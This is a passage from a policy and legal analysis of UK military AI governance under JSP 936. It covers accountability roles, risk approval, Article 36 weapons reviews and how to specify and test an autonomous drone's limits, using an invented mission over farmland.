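| Who | What they must or should do |
|---|---|
| Senior Responsible Owner, who leads a programme | Tell the RAISO about any medium-risk or high-risk AI project |
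| RAISO | Ensure that every AI project in the organisation has proper ethical assurance, and create whatever other roles that takes |
| Ethics manager, on large or ethically risky projects | Work with the safety and quality managers, and check that the project took legal advice |
| Risk owner | Judge whether the evidence is adequate, and tell everyone involved in operating the system about the remaining uncertainty |
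| Duty holder | Accept responsibility only if satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks |
| Executive board of each large organisation | Send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence |
| Operators and commanders | Answer for the system's use once forces deploy it |

The last row comes from the UN submission. JSP 936's chapter on governance doesn't mention the commander who authorises a mission. The directive covers her mostly as an "end user", a group in which the UK Ministry of Defence also puts maintainers and trainers. It also calls for training people who decide when to use these systems, so that they trust a system as much as is justified and no more.

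The duty holder's row gives someone outside the project a reason to refuse a system. Under the 2022 paper, nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of responsibility, and a duty holder should not accept those lines unless satisfied about control. A duty holder who was told that nobody knows how the drone treats farm machinery would have good grounds to refuse it for a square full of farms, though perhaps not for a desert.

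The scheme was unfinished when the ministry published it. A cover note dated November 2024 describes the directive as, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state", and includes an instruction for teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry left the details of the RAISO's job to a second part of the directive, which was due "over the course of 2024", according to the same note. Meanwhile, staff had preliminary guidance that was available only internally. According to the directive, the ministry also had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

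### Which risks reach ministers

A project team must assess a system's ethical risks at the start, and again whenever changes to the project alter the overall risk. The team rates each risk by its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the system. Minor and moderate risks stay within the organisation. Major risks go to defence-wide oversight, for example by the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or "by exception" to ministers.

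The UK Ministry of Defence gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", its term for physical force, and to novel or contentious uses. But even a weapons project has to go to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if its ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. A minister might never hear about a drone that can kill without anyone's approval if officials rate its risk low enough.

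Officials may rate the risk low because they use the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the controls are in place "and working as intended". Suppose the drone's navigation software would take it outside its square on one mission in 50, and a separate device prevents 99% of these departures. The residual risk is then one in 5,000 missions. If the device actually prevents only 80% of them, the risk is one in 250, or 20 times as high. The officials who approved the drone would have done the arithmetic correctly but assumed that the controls were as good as the engineers had said.

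There is good reason to use residual risk, because if officials ignored safety catches, they would rate nearly every weapon critical and ministers would have to approve even rifles. But an approval based on residual risk assumes that the system will behave predictably. The commander expects the drone to behave because senior people approved it, and they approved it because they expected its controls to work. Unless somebody has tested the controls, everyone in the chain is relying on an assumption that nobody has checked.

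Programme leaders must tell the RAISO about "medium or high risk" projects, but the ratings run from minor to critical, and none is called medium or high. Most people would probably take "moderate" to mean medium. A careful organisation would settle this in advance, because a RAISO might want to hear about a project that its leader considers low-risk.

The directive has stricter rules for systems that have already gone wrong. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. British policy would therefore require staff to ground the drone after the first harvester strike, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. A commander who launched it again the next morning without that review would be breaking a direct instruction as well as taking a foreseen risk.

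### Handing a system over

JSP 936 treats a system's move from developer to user as a transfer between two officers. The outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has properly established its accountability mechanisms. The incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using the product. Developers must pass on enough information for others to use their models with the risks in mind. This information should include assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have access to this information.

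Suppose the trial team saw the drone mistake a harvester's raised pipe for a launch tube, but left this out of the manual. In criminal law, the omission mainly helps the commander, but under JSP 936 it is itself a failure. The developers should have recorded the error, and the incoming RAISO should not have accepted the drone without learning what confuses it. If the outgoing RAISO knew that the receiving unit had nobody to read trial reports, they share the fault.

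The best feature of the British scheme is that it puts duties on the people who have the knowledge while they can still act on it. Its weakness is that an officer can formally accept a risk without understanding it. If a thick file arrives a week before a deployment, the officer can sign it, and the signature will look the same whether or not they read the whole file.

Secrecy makes the transfer harder. The ministry accepts that security and intellectual property may prevent full visibility, and asks for "alternative strategies" to reach sufficient understanding. For example, a supplier that will not reveal its training data might let the ministry run its own tests. The commander could then learn how often the drone makes mistakes, but the tests would be less helpful for working out which vehicles cause them. The ministry also requires suppliers to demonstrate their competence, and to argue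 convincingly that any third-party software they use has not undermined confidence in the AI.

The UK Ministry of Defence sets a stricter standard for foreign AI that its own forces use than for an ally's use of British AI. When British forces use AI from another country, the RAISO, through their delegates, *must* be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI with an ally, the RAISO *should* be satisfied, as far as possible, that the ally's use will be in line with that policy. The ministry defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended good practice.

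The rule on imports covers the outputs of an ally's AI as well as the software itself. If the commander had learned from an allied network that there were launchers in her square, someone on the British side should already have checked whether that network met British standards. This is hard to do in a fast-moving coalition operation, where intelligence may pass through several countries' systems before it reaches her. The ministry acknowledges that discussions continue on how to make ethical and technical standards work between partners, and it supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard.

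### What is left to the commander

At least half a dozen people have accepted some responsibility for the drone by the time the commander gives her order. The United Kingdom maintains that their involvement does not shift "command accountability" to developers. Once forces deploy a system, the trained operators and commanders at every level are accountable. The specification given to developers must ensure that the user can rely on the system in a way that supports this accountability.

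So the commander may rely on the drone, and she remains accountable for what it does. These positions are compatible if being accountable means having to explain her decision, since she can say that she read the file, stayed within the limits and had no reason to expect the strike. They are much harder to reconcile if it means taking the blame, because the same explanation seems to show that she deserves none. The British documents use "responsibility" and "accountability" side by side without separating the two meanings, which becomes a problem when somebody dies.

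British law on self-driving cars takes the opposite approach. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called an authorised self-driving entity answers for how an authorised car drives itself. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from the driving, such as running a red light, but must take over after a valid request from the car. The company can lose its authorisation if the car no longer drives safely and legally, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. This makes whoever knows most about the software responsible for it. The case for applying the same approach to military systems is strongest where a developer hides a known fault. It is weaker for the order itself, because a passenger picks only a destination, whereas a commander decides that a place is worth attacking and that farmers nearby should bear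 some risk. Few people would want a company to answer for that decision or have a say in it.

A mixed system could hold the commander responsible for the decision to attack and the supplier responsible, with real penalties, for what it said about the drone. JSP 936 partly does this by requiring suppliers to prove their claims to the ministry. But the directive has no offences like those in the 2024 Act, so the consequences for a supplier whose claims turn out to be false depend on the contract and the general law.

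### Outside scrutiny

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee supported the government's aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible, but found that its practice fell short of it. Among other things, the committee wanted human control over autonomous weapons assured throughout their lifecycle and asked the government to adopt a working definition of them.

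Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the inquiry that different groups define terms such as autonomy in ways that suit their own interests. He also pointed to a withdrawn British doctrine that counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent. Hardly any machine would have met that definition at the time. His own broad definition covers any weapon that uses machine autonomy to select targets and apply force without immediate human control, which would include the invented drone.

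The government replied, in Computer Weekly's summary, that caution was already built into its whole approach, and it declined to adopt a definition. The 2022 paper had already given some of the reasons: international agreement on a definition would be hard to reach, and new technology could make any approach redundant or let people get round it.

The ministry has needed definitions despite the reasonable fear that they would go out of date, and it now has several. JSP 936 gives a working description of an autonomous system. A ministry review in 2026 used the term for anything that can "sense, decide, and act with some degree of independent decision making", which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. The UN submission defines full autonomy by the absence of human involvement and accountability. With a working definition of autonomous weapons, a commander could have known which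 of her weapons need special care. She now depends on officials having identified the drone and sent it through the right process.

*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, makes a related complaint about the human involvement test, calling it "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and saying that nobody can know how it will operate in practice. The ministry answers, in both the 2022 paper and the UN submission, that weapons and their uses vary too much for a single form of control. A rule strict enough for a drone over farmland might leave a ship undefended against missiles.

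A vague general test can work if the decisions made under it are specific, and paragraph 58 of JSP 936 requires someone to record the form of human involvement for each agreed use. A court or an inquiry might one day read that record, but the public usually can't, so an outsider can't tell whether a decision was demanding or lax. The Ministry of Defence promises as much transparency as security allows, which may not be much for a weapon in service.

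The Ministry of Defence brought in some outsiders through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it set up in 2021. The ministry describes the panel as a key component of its commitment to responsible AI, and says it meets several times a year to offer advice, scrutiny and challenge. The panel cannot make decisions. According to the 2022 paper, it also had no part in creating the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, probably the subject on which outsiders most wanted to be heard.

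The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met on 3 December 2025 for the first time since February, and for only the eleventh time overall. The chief scientific adviser stood in as chair, and the ministry had not yet confirmed a future chair. Members said that the ministry could make more use of them, for instance by holding more meetings. They also wanted it to establish ways for people to disagree with a machine, given how predictability, autonomy and control are related. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the panel had been inactive.

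### Taking the human out of the loop

At the same December meeting, officials told the panel that they were considering an update to the 2022 policy because both the technology and the threats had changed. One sign of what an update might involve came on 20 February 2026, when the Ministry of Defence opened its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) with a three-week call for evidence. The review acknowledges that safety is essential, but it aims to make regulation "as permissive and simple as possible" so that industry can deliver faster.

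The six questions in the call cover burdens, barriers, necessary changes and what would help the sector to grow, but not whether the rules leave anybody unaccountable. The review focuses on safety and operational regulations from development to deployment, and also invites evidence about any other policy that adds time or cost. JSP 936 adds both by design, because somebody has to spend time finding out what causes the drone to make mistakes. The risk for the commander is that a faster process would give her the drone sooner, with the same signatures but less evidence behind them.

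In May, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop. But he added that Britain needs to be able to remove that person in some circumstances, since its adversaries would not keep one. The newspaper's *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Carns insisted that his views were consistent with government policy.

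He was probably right, which may be more worrying than if he had been wrong. A human in the loop usually means a person who approves each attack, and the 2022 policy has never required one. It accepts control through parameters set in advance. Carns mentioned British missiles that already fly forward, identify targets and strike them, which fits Brimstone in its indirect mode. Ministers can have more weapons of that kind under the existing test, but they would have to change the policy to make human involvement itself optional, as the officials in the report want.

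The newspaper also quoted Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, who warned that removing humans from targeting decisions could put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and protecting civilians. An accident earlier that month may illustrate her concern. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to Western officials, the Latvian military discussed a theory that the drones had been aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, perhaps because of jamming. If so, whoever launched them had chosen a lawful type of target, but the drones hit a similar facility in the wrong country.

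Over the summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary of the year, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

### The Digital Targeting Web

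The largest of these ambitions, the Digital Targeting Web, affects the commander before she gives any order. It is a planned network that connects sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, and it is meant to find and strike targets fast enough to overwhelm an enemy. The government has pledged more than a billion pounds to it and committed to a first working version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, according to Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI. Sylvia thinks the foundations are strong but sees gaps in implementation, including a shortage of digital skills in the organisations that have to design, assure and operate the web.

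Retired General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the defence review behind the project, described it to MPs in July 2026. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, he said AI would manage the data, with "clever people" supervising, and the web would support decisions such as ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

With the web, software might have produced the commander's intelligence about launchers in the square, ranked the square above other places and suggested the drone. If the launchers were never there, the mission could go wrong even though her expectations about the drone were well founded. The drone would then spend half an hour looking among tractors for the closest match to a launcher.

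In December 2025, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the ethics panel that a false output from this kind of software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard it. Members replied that tools used long before a targeting decision can have an invisible but significant influence on it. They suggested keeping track of where AI systems had informed the many smaller decisions along the way, and of how people had checked them. Without such records, the commander could not find out which of her facts came from an AI system.

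An American case shows how people can misunderstand who is responsible for a task even when a contract assigns it. On 28 February 2026 an American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Drone Wars UK cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some American staff had expected Maven, their AI targeting system, to flag out-of-date intelligence. People familiar with the supplier's contracts told Bloomberg that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the information in the system, and that it was not uncommon for users' understanding to differ from the contract. If this account is correct, staff relied on the software for a check that was their responsibility under the contract. The Pentagon had not published its own findings more than six months after the strike.

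Paragraphs 56 to 58 of JSP 936 are designed to prevent this kind of confusion, but they depend on people reading what the project team wrote down. The number of parties is also growing. The ministry has contracted 26 companies to supply software that supports the British Army's targeting decisions, and each will make its own assumptions about what users will check.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also reported in November 2026 on documents that describe targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". This might still pass the British test, because the ministry could call it real-time supervision if a person watches the system and can stop it. A lot depends on who decides what counts as an exception. If the software refers a target to a person only when its confidence score is low, it will not refer a harvester that it wrongly scores well above the threshold, as the drone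 did in the invented mission.

Outside scrutiny may be weakening as these plans advance. Drone Wars UK reports that the ministry has replaced the ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The new group might be more useful than the panel, which met once in ten months. Drone Wars UK also reports that ministers have given a new taskforce £100 million to speed up military AI, and have exempted it from standard financial and procedural controls. With those exemptions, the taskforce is likely to get systems to commanders quickly, and they will need to know which checks it skipped.

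### The talks in Geneva

The UK has preferred to settle these questions through shared norms rather than a new treaty. In 2024 it told the UN that the right forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which governments had long discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. It called the convention's consensus rule crucial. It wanted the expert group there to write an authoritative statement of how existing law applies, together with best practice. Such a statement could explain what human involvement should look like in different settings without creating new obligations.

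Before the convention's review meeting in November 2026, Drone Wars UK complained that the larger military states had weakened the draft text and removed key elements. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding ("U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty", November 2026).

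Britain could have blocked this decision under the consensus rule but did not. The result is compatible with its position, since the experts could still produce the non-binding statement it asked for in 2024. Nothing changes for British commanders in the meantime. The experts will have to decide whether to write limits on targets, area and duration into the rules, as the ICRC recommends, or let each government set them according to how it reads the context, as Britain does now.

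## Defining the authorised use and reviewing its legality

A British commander who sends out an armed drone already sets limits on its targets, area and time. But she writes her order for people, who fill in what it leaves out. A lieutenant would understand "attack any air-defence vehicle in the square for the next 30 minutes". An engineer who has to show that a drone will obey it, though, would ask when the 30 minutes start, and what should happen if a launcher drives out of the square while a missile is on its way. Until someone answers such questions, nobody can test whether the drone obeys the order, and the commander has no good reason to expect it to.

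### From an order to four claims

In paragraphs 74 to 78 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires a project team to define the system's operating context, explain it to risk owners and operators, and limit the system's behaviour in place, time or function. The team must also set performance targets for that context, decide how the system should respond to reasonably foreseeable inputs outside its design, and then demonstrate that the system meets the targets and responds as intended.

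For the invented mission, these rules lead to four claims. The numbers are illustrative, and no ministry or court has endorsed them.

| Claim | What the drone does | What JSP 936 asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A | It never attacks outside the area | A limit of place |
| B | It never attacks after 30 minutes | A limit of time |
| C | It attacks something outside the permitted target class in at most 1 mission in 1,000, shown with 95% confidence | A performance target |
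| D | It stops attacking when it loses its position fix or meets conditions outside its design | A defined response to inputs outside the design |

A single attack outside the square would prove claim A false, but claim C tolerates a few mistakes, so one attack on a tractor would not disprove it. Engineers can try to prove and enforce A, B and D because ordinary code can compare a position or a time with a limit, and they can trace the requirement to the lines that meet it. The ministry notes that machine learning often prevents this tracing. Engineers can only measure C, because no line of code makes the drone spare tractors. The team has to show instead that the training method and the data together achieve what the requirement intended.

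Moving targets complicate Claim A. Suppose the drone fires at a launcher moving at 40 km/h towards the edge of the square, and the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. The launcher covers about 220 metres in that time, so the missile could land outside the area even if the launcher was inside it when the drone fired. One solution is to let the drone fire only at vehicles at least 250 metres inside the boundary, which also leaves a little room for navigation errors. This shrinks the usable area from 16 square kilometres to about 12. If the commander needs all 16, she has to authorise a larger square, and her staff have to find out what is in the extra strip.

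Claim B has the same problem at the end of the period, because a missile that takes 20 seconds to reach its target must leave the drone by 29 minutes and 40 seconds. The start is also ambiguous. If the drone's base is 15 minutes' flight away, counting from the drone's launch would use up half the period before the search began. Setting the limit as a time of day, such as no attacks after 14:30, avoids this ambiguity. It also fits the reason for the limit, which is that the commander's intelligence goes out of date whether or not the drone has arrived.

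The drone may miss both triggers in claim D. It can detect the loss of a satellite signal, but if an enemy broadcasts a false signal, the drone will have a precise but wrong position, and claim A may fail as well. "Conditions outside its design" are even harder to detect, and the ministry accepts that teams are unlikely to identify every possible input of this kind. A team would do better to replace the phrase with a list of things the drone can measure, such as light, visibility, height, and the disagreement between two independent estimates of its position. The team also has to decide what the drone does after it stops attacking, since a drone that has lost its position can't reliably fly home.

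For claim C, testers must score each attack against the permitted target class, which is what the commander allows the drone to attack, and not against the target profile in its software. The drone only attacks what matches the profile, so scoring against the profile would count every attack as correct.

Claim C also depends on how many harmless vehicles are in the square. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless vehicle in 100,000 for a launcher, and that its mistakes are independent. With 100 harmless vehicles in the square, the drone would attack one of them on about 1 mission in 1,000 and just satisfy the claim. With 500 at harvest time, it would attack one on about 1 mission in 200, making the claim false even though the software was no worse. The operating context therefore has to include a rough number of harmless vehicles as well as the terrain and weather.

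A drone could satisfy all four claims and still carry out an unlawful attack. A launcher parked beside a full school may be inside the area, within the period and in the target class. None of the claims covers proportionality. The commander has to judge that before launch, or someone has to judge it while they can still recall the drone.

### Who may set the tolerance

In claim C, the tolerance of 1 in 1,000 limits how often the drone may make a mistake, and the 95% describes the strength of the evidence that it meets that limit. If the true rate were higher than 1 in 1,000, the tests would have had at most a 5% chance of turning out so well. More testing can raise the confidence, but meeting a stricter tolerance requires a better drone or an easier mission.

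JSP 936 doesn't name the person who sets these numbers, but it gives some grounds for choosing them. Confidence must be proportionate to the risk of failure. Where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the UK Ministry of Defence suggests it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent", meaning roughly that it does no worse overall.

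This comparison is attractive because it doesn't require a machine to be perfect when pilots aren't required to be. But it depends on knowing how often pilots attack the wrong vehicle in similar places, and that figure may not exist. Comparing overall error rates can also hide a change in who gets killed. If the drone made half as many mistakes as pilots, but nearly all of its mistakes were attacks on farm machinery, farmers could be worse off.

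The law doesn't set a number either. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty about a target means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The law requires as much certainty as is reasonably achievable in the circumstances, so a headquarters that chooses its time and place must be more certain than a patrol that has walked into an ambush. These figures concern one target rather than errors per mission, but they suggest how to think about claim C. Like the headquarters, the commander in the invented mission can wait or ask for another photograph, which argues for a strict tolerance.

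The supplier shouldn't choose the tolerance, because a drone with a loose one would be easier to sell. Sari and Evans argue that only the state can decide what its legal obligations require, and add that many British AI firms have no in-house lawyers. They also think the ministry has given firms too little legal guidance. By their count, JSP 936 has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones. When they wrote, the ministry had not yet published the legal governance section of the directive's second part.

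The commander shouldn't set the tolerated risk of a wrongful attack alone either, since she might relax it when she most wanted the launchers destroyed. It is probably most defensible for the ministry to set a ceiling for each kind of use, approved at a level of authority that matches the risk, and to let commanders tighten it but not loosen it. Whoever sets the ceiling should record the consequences of a mistake, the consequences of using the alternatives to the drone, and the expected number of missions. A tolerance that seems strict for a raid may be too lax for a war, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 per mission means about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful attack in fifty missions and about a 63% chance in a thousand.

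A tolerance based on average performance doesn't permit a commander to ignore evidence about a particular mission. If she sees a photograph of harvesters with raised pipes in her square, she has reason to think that this mission is worse than average, and she can no longer rely on the average.

### The weapons review

Lawyers have to decide whether a weapon is lawful before it reaches a commander. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* explains that the rule does not prescribe a method for this review. Many states may be ignoring the rule. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known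 to conduct such reviews, although more than 170 have joined the protocol.

Britain conducts legal reviews of new weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes the procedure, and the UK Government still referred to that description in a 2026 submission to the UN. Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force, who work outside their own services' chains of command, review a weapon at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. One lawyer follows the project and drafts the advice. The procurement team confirms that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer must also approve and sign the advice. The lawyers may record limits on the weapon's use. They also review weapons that Britain buys from abroad, even if the other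 country has already reviewed them.

These three points suit a weapon that the ministry orders and then waits years to receive. Sari and Evans observe that firms now develop many AI systems with private money and offer the ministry a finished product. Article 36 doesn't apply while a firm works independently of government, so a lawyer might first examine the drone when its software is complete. If the lawyer found a problem, the ministry would have to pay for a redesign, restrict the drone's use or abandon it, and there would be pressure to interpret the law generously. When troops need something urgently, the lawyers may give their first advice orally. Sari and Evans also report that the legal branch responsible for reviews is already stretched and has no mandate to advise start-ups and other firms that are new to defence.

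It is less clear whether the duty covers software that only helps a commander decide, such as a program that directed her to the square. Buchan would include AI that identifies targets, because it directly affects a force's ability to attack. Sari and Evans argue that software which merely contributes to a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. British practice seems closer to Buchan's view, since the UK Ministry of Defence lists software for processing target data as needing review.

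### Normal use of a machine that chooses its actions

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Otherwise they could hardly approve a rifle, since a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. They can usually tell use from misuse of a rifle by what the person holding it does. With the drone, part of the use is what the software does after launch. If the drone fires on a harvester during a mission that its manual allows, nobody has misused it. Reviewers should therefore treat the mistakes that tests reveal as part of normal use. Buchan quotes a similar view from the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who holds that a weapon's foreseeable effects, as well as its expected use, can justify a ban or conditions.

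Expected use also has to mean what units actually expect to do. If the manual restricts the drone to daylight but units fly it at dusk in every exercise, dusk is part of its expected use, and a lawyer who read only the manual would miss that use.

Reviewers can attach conditions to a system's use, but they cannot decide in advance whether each attack will be lawful, because distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on circumstances that the commander usually knows better. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer could turn these results into a checklist for commanders. For the drone, the checklist might specify daylight, dry ground, certain models of launcher and no more than 100 other vehicles in the square.

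### What the lawyer needs from the engineers

A lawyer reviewing the drone needs to know whether testers showed it any harvesters and what it fired on when it was wrong, which an average error rate doesn't show. The lawyer also needs to know which version of the software they tested and in what conditions, what the training images left out, and how the drone responds to something unfamiliar. The British lawyers require trial results, including live firings and computer modelling, as soon as they are available, and list them in footnotes so that readers can check what the advice relies on. JSP 936 adds an analysis of which functions belong to people and which to the machine, partly as evidence for legal reviews.

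Buchan warns that if engineers cannot explain a weapon's good test results, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement", but the ministry relies on testing. The disagreement matters most when conditions change, because the old test results are then weaker evidence. If engineers know that the drone responds to long tubes and dust, the lawyer can ask about harvesters before anyone has tested the drone on one. If they don't know what it responds to, the lawyer should keep the authorised use very close to the test conditions.

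Biased or incomplete training data, learning during use and deliberate deception make the review harder still. An enemy might alter a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control. If those restrictions aren't enough, the reviewer may conclude that nobody can use it lawfully.

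A weakness of the British procedure is that the procurement team checks the lawyer's understanding of the technology. That team knows the drone well, but it also has an interest in getting it into service. An independent tester who had spent a month trying to make the drone fail would be a better person to do the check.

### When to review again

Britain requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan prefers a new review only after a material change. He would require one if programmers modified network-defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not if engineers made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives.

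This is how a cautious reviewer might apply these ideas to the invented drone.

| Change | New review? |
|---|---|
| A lighter airframe with the same camera and software | No, if tests confirm that the images are just as steady |
| Retrained recognition software | Yes, even if the average error rate falls, because the drone may make different mistakes |
| A new camera | Yes, because the software will receive different images |
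| A new type of target | Yes |
| A move from desert to farmland | Yes, unless the earlier review covered farmland |
| The enemy starts mounting launchers on farm lorries | Yes, because the old test results no longer describe the task |
| Britain accepts a new treaty on autonomous weapons | Yes, because the legal standard has changed |

The lorries are the easiest change to miss because the drone itself has not changed. Buchan's test might not cover them, since it focuses on changes to the weapon, means or method and on changes in the law. The British test probably would, if officials counted a new kind of enemy vehicle as a change in use.

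The British rule is safer for software that has learned from data, because engineers often can't tell beforehand whether a change is material. But taken literally, it would require a few busy lawyers to review every software patch. Engineers and lawyers could instead agree in advance which changes only require repeating the tests, and which test results would require another legal review of the drone.

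### Fixing intent in advance

After lawyers have approved the drone, someone still has to put the commander's intentions into it. Devitt proposes doing this with an advance control directive, a document that commanders prepare before the mission. Her nine suggested items include the suitable terrain and weather, the missions and parameters that the directive authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and the records that the system must keep. Claims A to D would fit easily among the mission parameters. The directive would also preserve the commander's reasons, so that investigators could later compare a strike with what the commander had wanted.

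Devitt leaves the specific limits to each state. She also acknowledges that research has largely failed to link advance care directives, her medical model, to the outcomes that matter, even though patients have used them for decades. Clinical conditions change quickly, and few conversations beforehand are deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they have planned for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind. This is more reassuring about the drone's area and time limits than about its targets, because a drone can follow its directive and still misidentify what is in the square. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports an enemy truck ahead with 95% confidence, when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels.

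*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the limits in a form a machine can apply. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a planner drafts a mission plan in the usual format for military orders and adds machine-readable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a rule that states a condition, what the rule permits or forbids, and what notice it requires. The officer who approves the plan goes on record as the person who set its scope.

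The worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in mountains where the radio link often drops. Before launch, the drone receives four clauses. A dedicated chip checks each manoeuvre against them and blocks any that falls outside them, with or without a link. If the commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation takes effect only when the link returns. Even without a link, the drone's authority lapses when it reaches the limits in the plan.

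This would suit claims A and B, and the parts of D that depend on things a drone can measure. Blycha and colleagues also suggest clauses for target classes, but such a clause can only check the label that the recognition software supplies. If the software labels a harvester as a launcher, the chip matches "launcher" to the permitted list and lets the drone fire, so claim C remains as uncertain as before.

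Another part of the proposal is more useful for weapons reviews. Blycha and colleagues would register the exact state of a system's software and tie the review to it, so an unauthorised change would be a reason to withdraw the system's authority. Lawyers would no longer depend on someone remembering to tell them that engineers had retrained the drone.

The architecture is still largely a design. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they say their claims about preventing failures still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks on the system. They rely on the commander and the legal officer to assess distinction and proportionality. An officer could approve a plan without reading it, and the system would record the approval but not prevent it.

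Neither proposal guarantees that the limits programmed into the machine match what the commander intended. If a staff officer entered 4 km as the radius of a circle instead of the side of a square, the drone could operate over about 50 square kilometres rather than 16. Written directives and machine-readable clauses would work better together, because a reader could compare the intention with the rule, though someone would still have to check both on a map before launch.

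### Where the wording goes wrong

The term "air-defence vehicle" is hard to apply to photographs. It clearly includes a launcher with missiles on it. It might also include the radar lorry, the lorry that carries spare missiles, a pickup with a heavy machine gun, and a launcher that burnt out last week. If the class is vague, testers can't score claim C, because they won't agree on which attacks were mistakes. A simple check is to give two officers the same hundred photographs and ask each separately which vehicles the drone may attack. If their answers differ, the order isn't precise enough to give to a machine. A list of vehicle models and conditions would be clearer, but the drone would then miss any launcher that isn't on the list.

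Some limits are clear, but no sensor on board can detect whether they apply. A lieutenant can follow the instruction "Do not attack if civilians are nearby", but a drone with a downward-facing camera can't see a family in a barn or tell who is driving a lorry. Engineers may substitute something measurable, such as no human-sized heat source within 100 metres, but that is a different rule, and it may miss people indoors. The commander should know about the substitution. If it isn't good enough, a person has to check the site before launch or approve the shot. If neither is possible, the commander shouldn't send the drone.

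The most dangerous mismatch may be between a sound legal review and an order that is within the commander's authority but that the review doesn't cover. Suppose the lawyers approved the drone for use in deserts, in daylight, with an operator who confirms each target, and the commander orders it used over farmland, at dusk, without confirmation. Claim C then has little evidence to support it, and the commander has removed a human check that the approval assumed.

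JSP 936 requires clear communication of any controls that keep a system's use lawful, and Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. The simplest safeguard is for one of those advisers to check the order against each of the review's conditions. The adviser should also ask to see the review, to confirm that it took place. According to Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule requiring such reviews, the armed forces minister Nick Harvey once told MPs that a review had found depleted uranium weapons permissible. No such review had taken place, and he apologised for what he called an error made in good faith.

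## Testing how often the system departs from the order

Claim C is that the drone attacks something outside the permitted target class in at most 1 mission in 1,000. To support it, testers have to fly missions and count mistakes. The drone can fly without live missiles and record each moment it would have fired, while tractors, lorries and a few real launchers drive about below it. Testers need a great many missions, and good reason to think these resemble the ones the commander will order.

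### How many clean missions are enough

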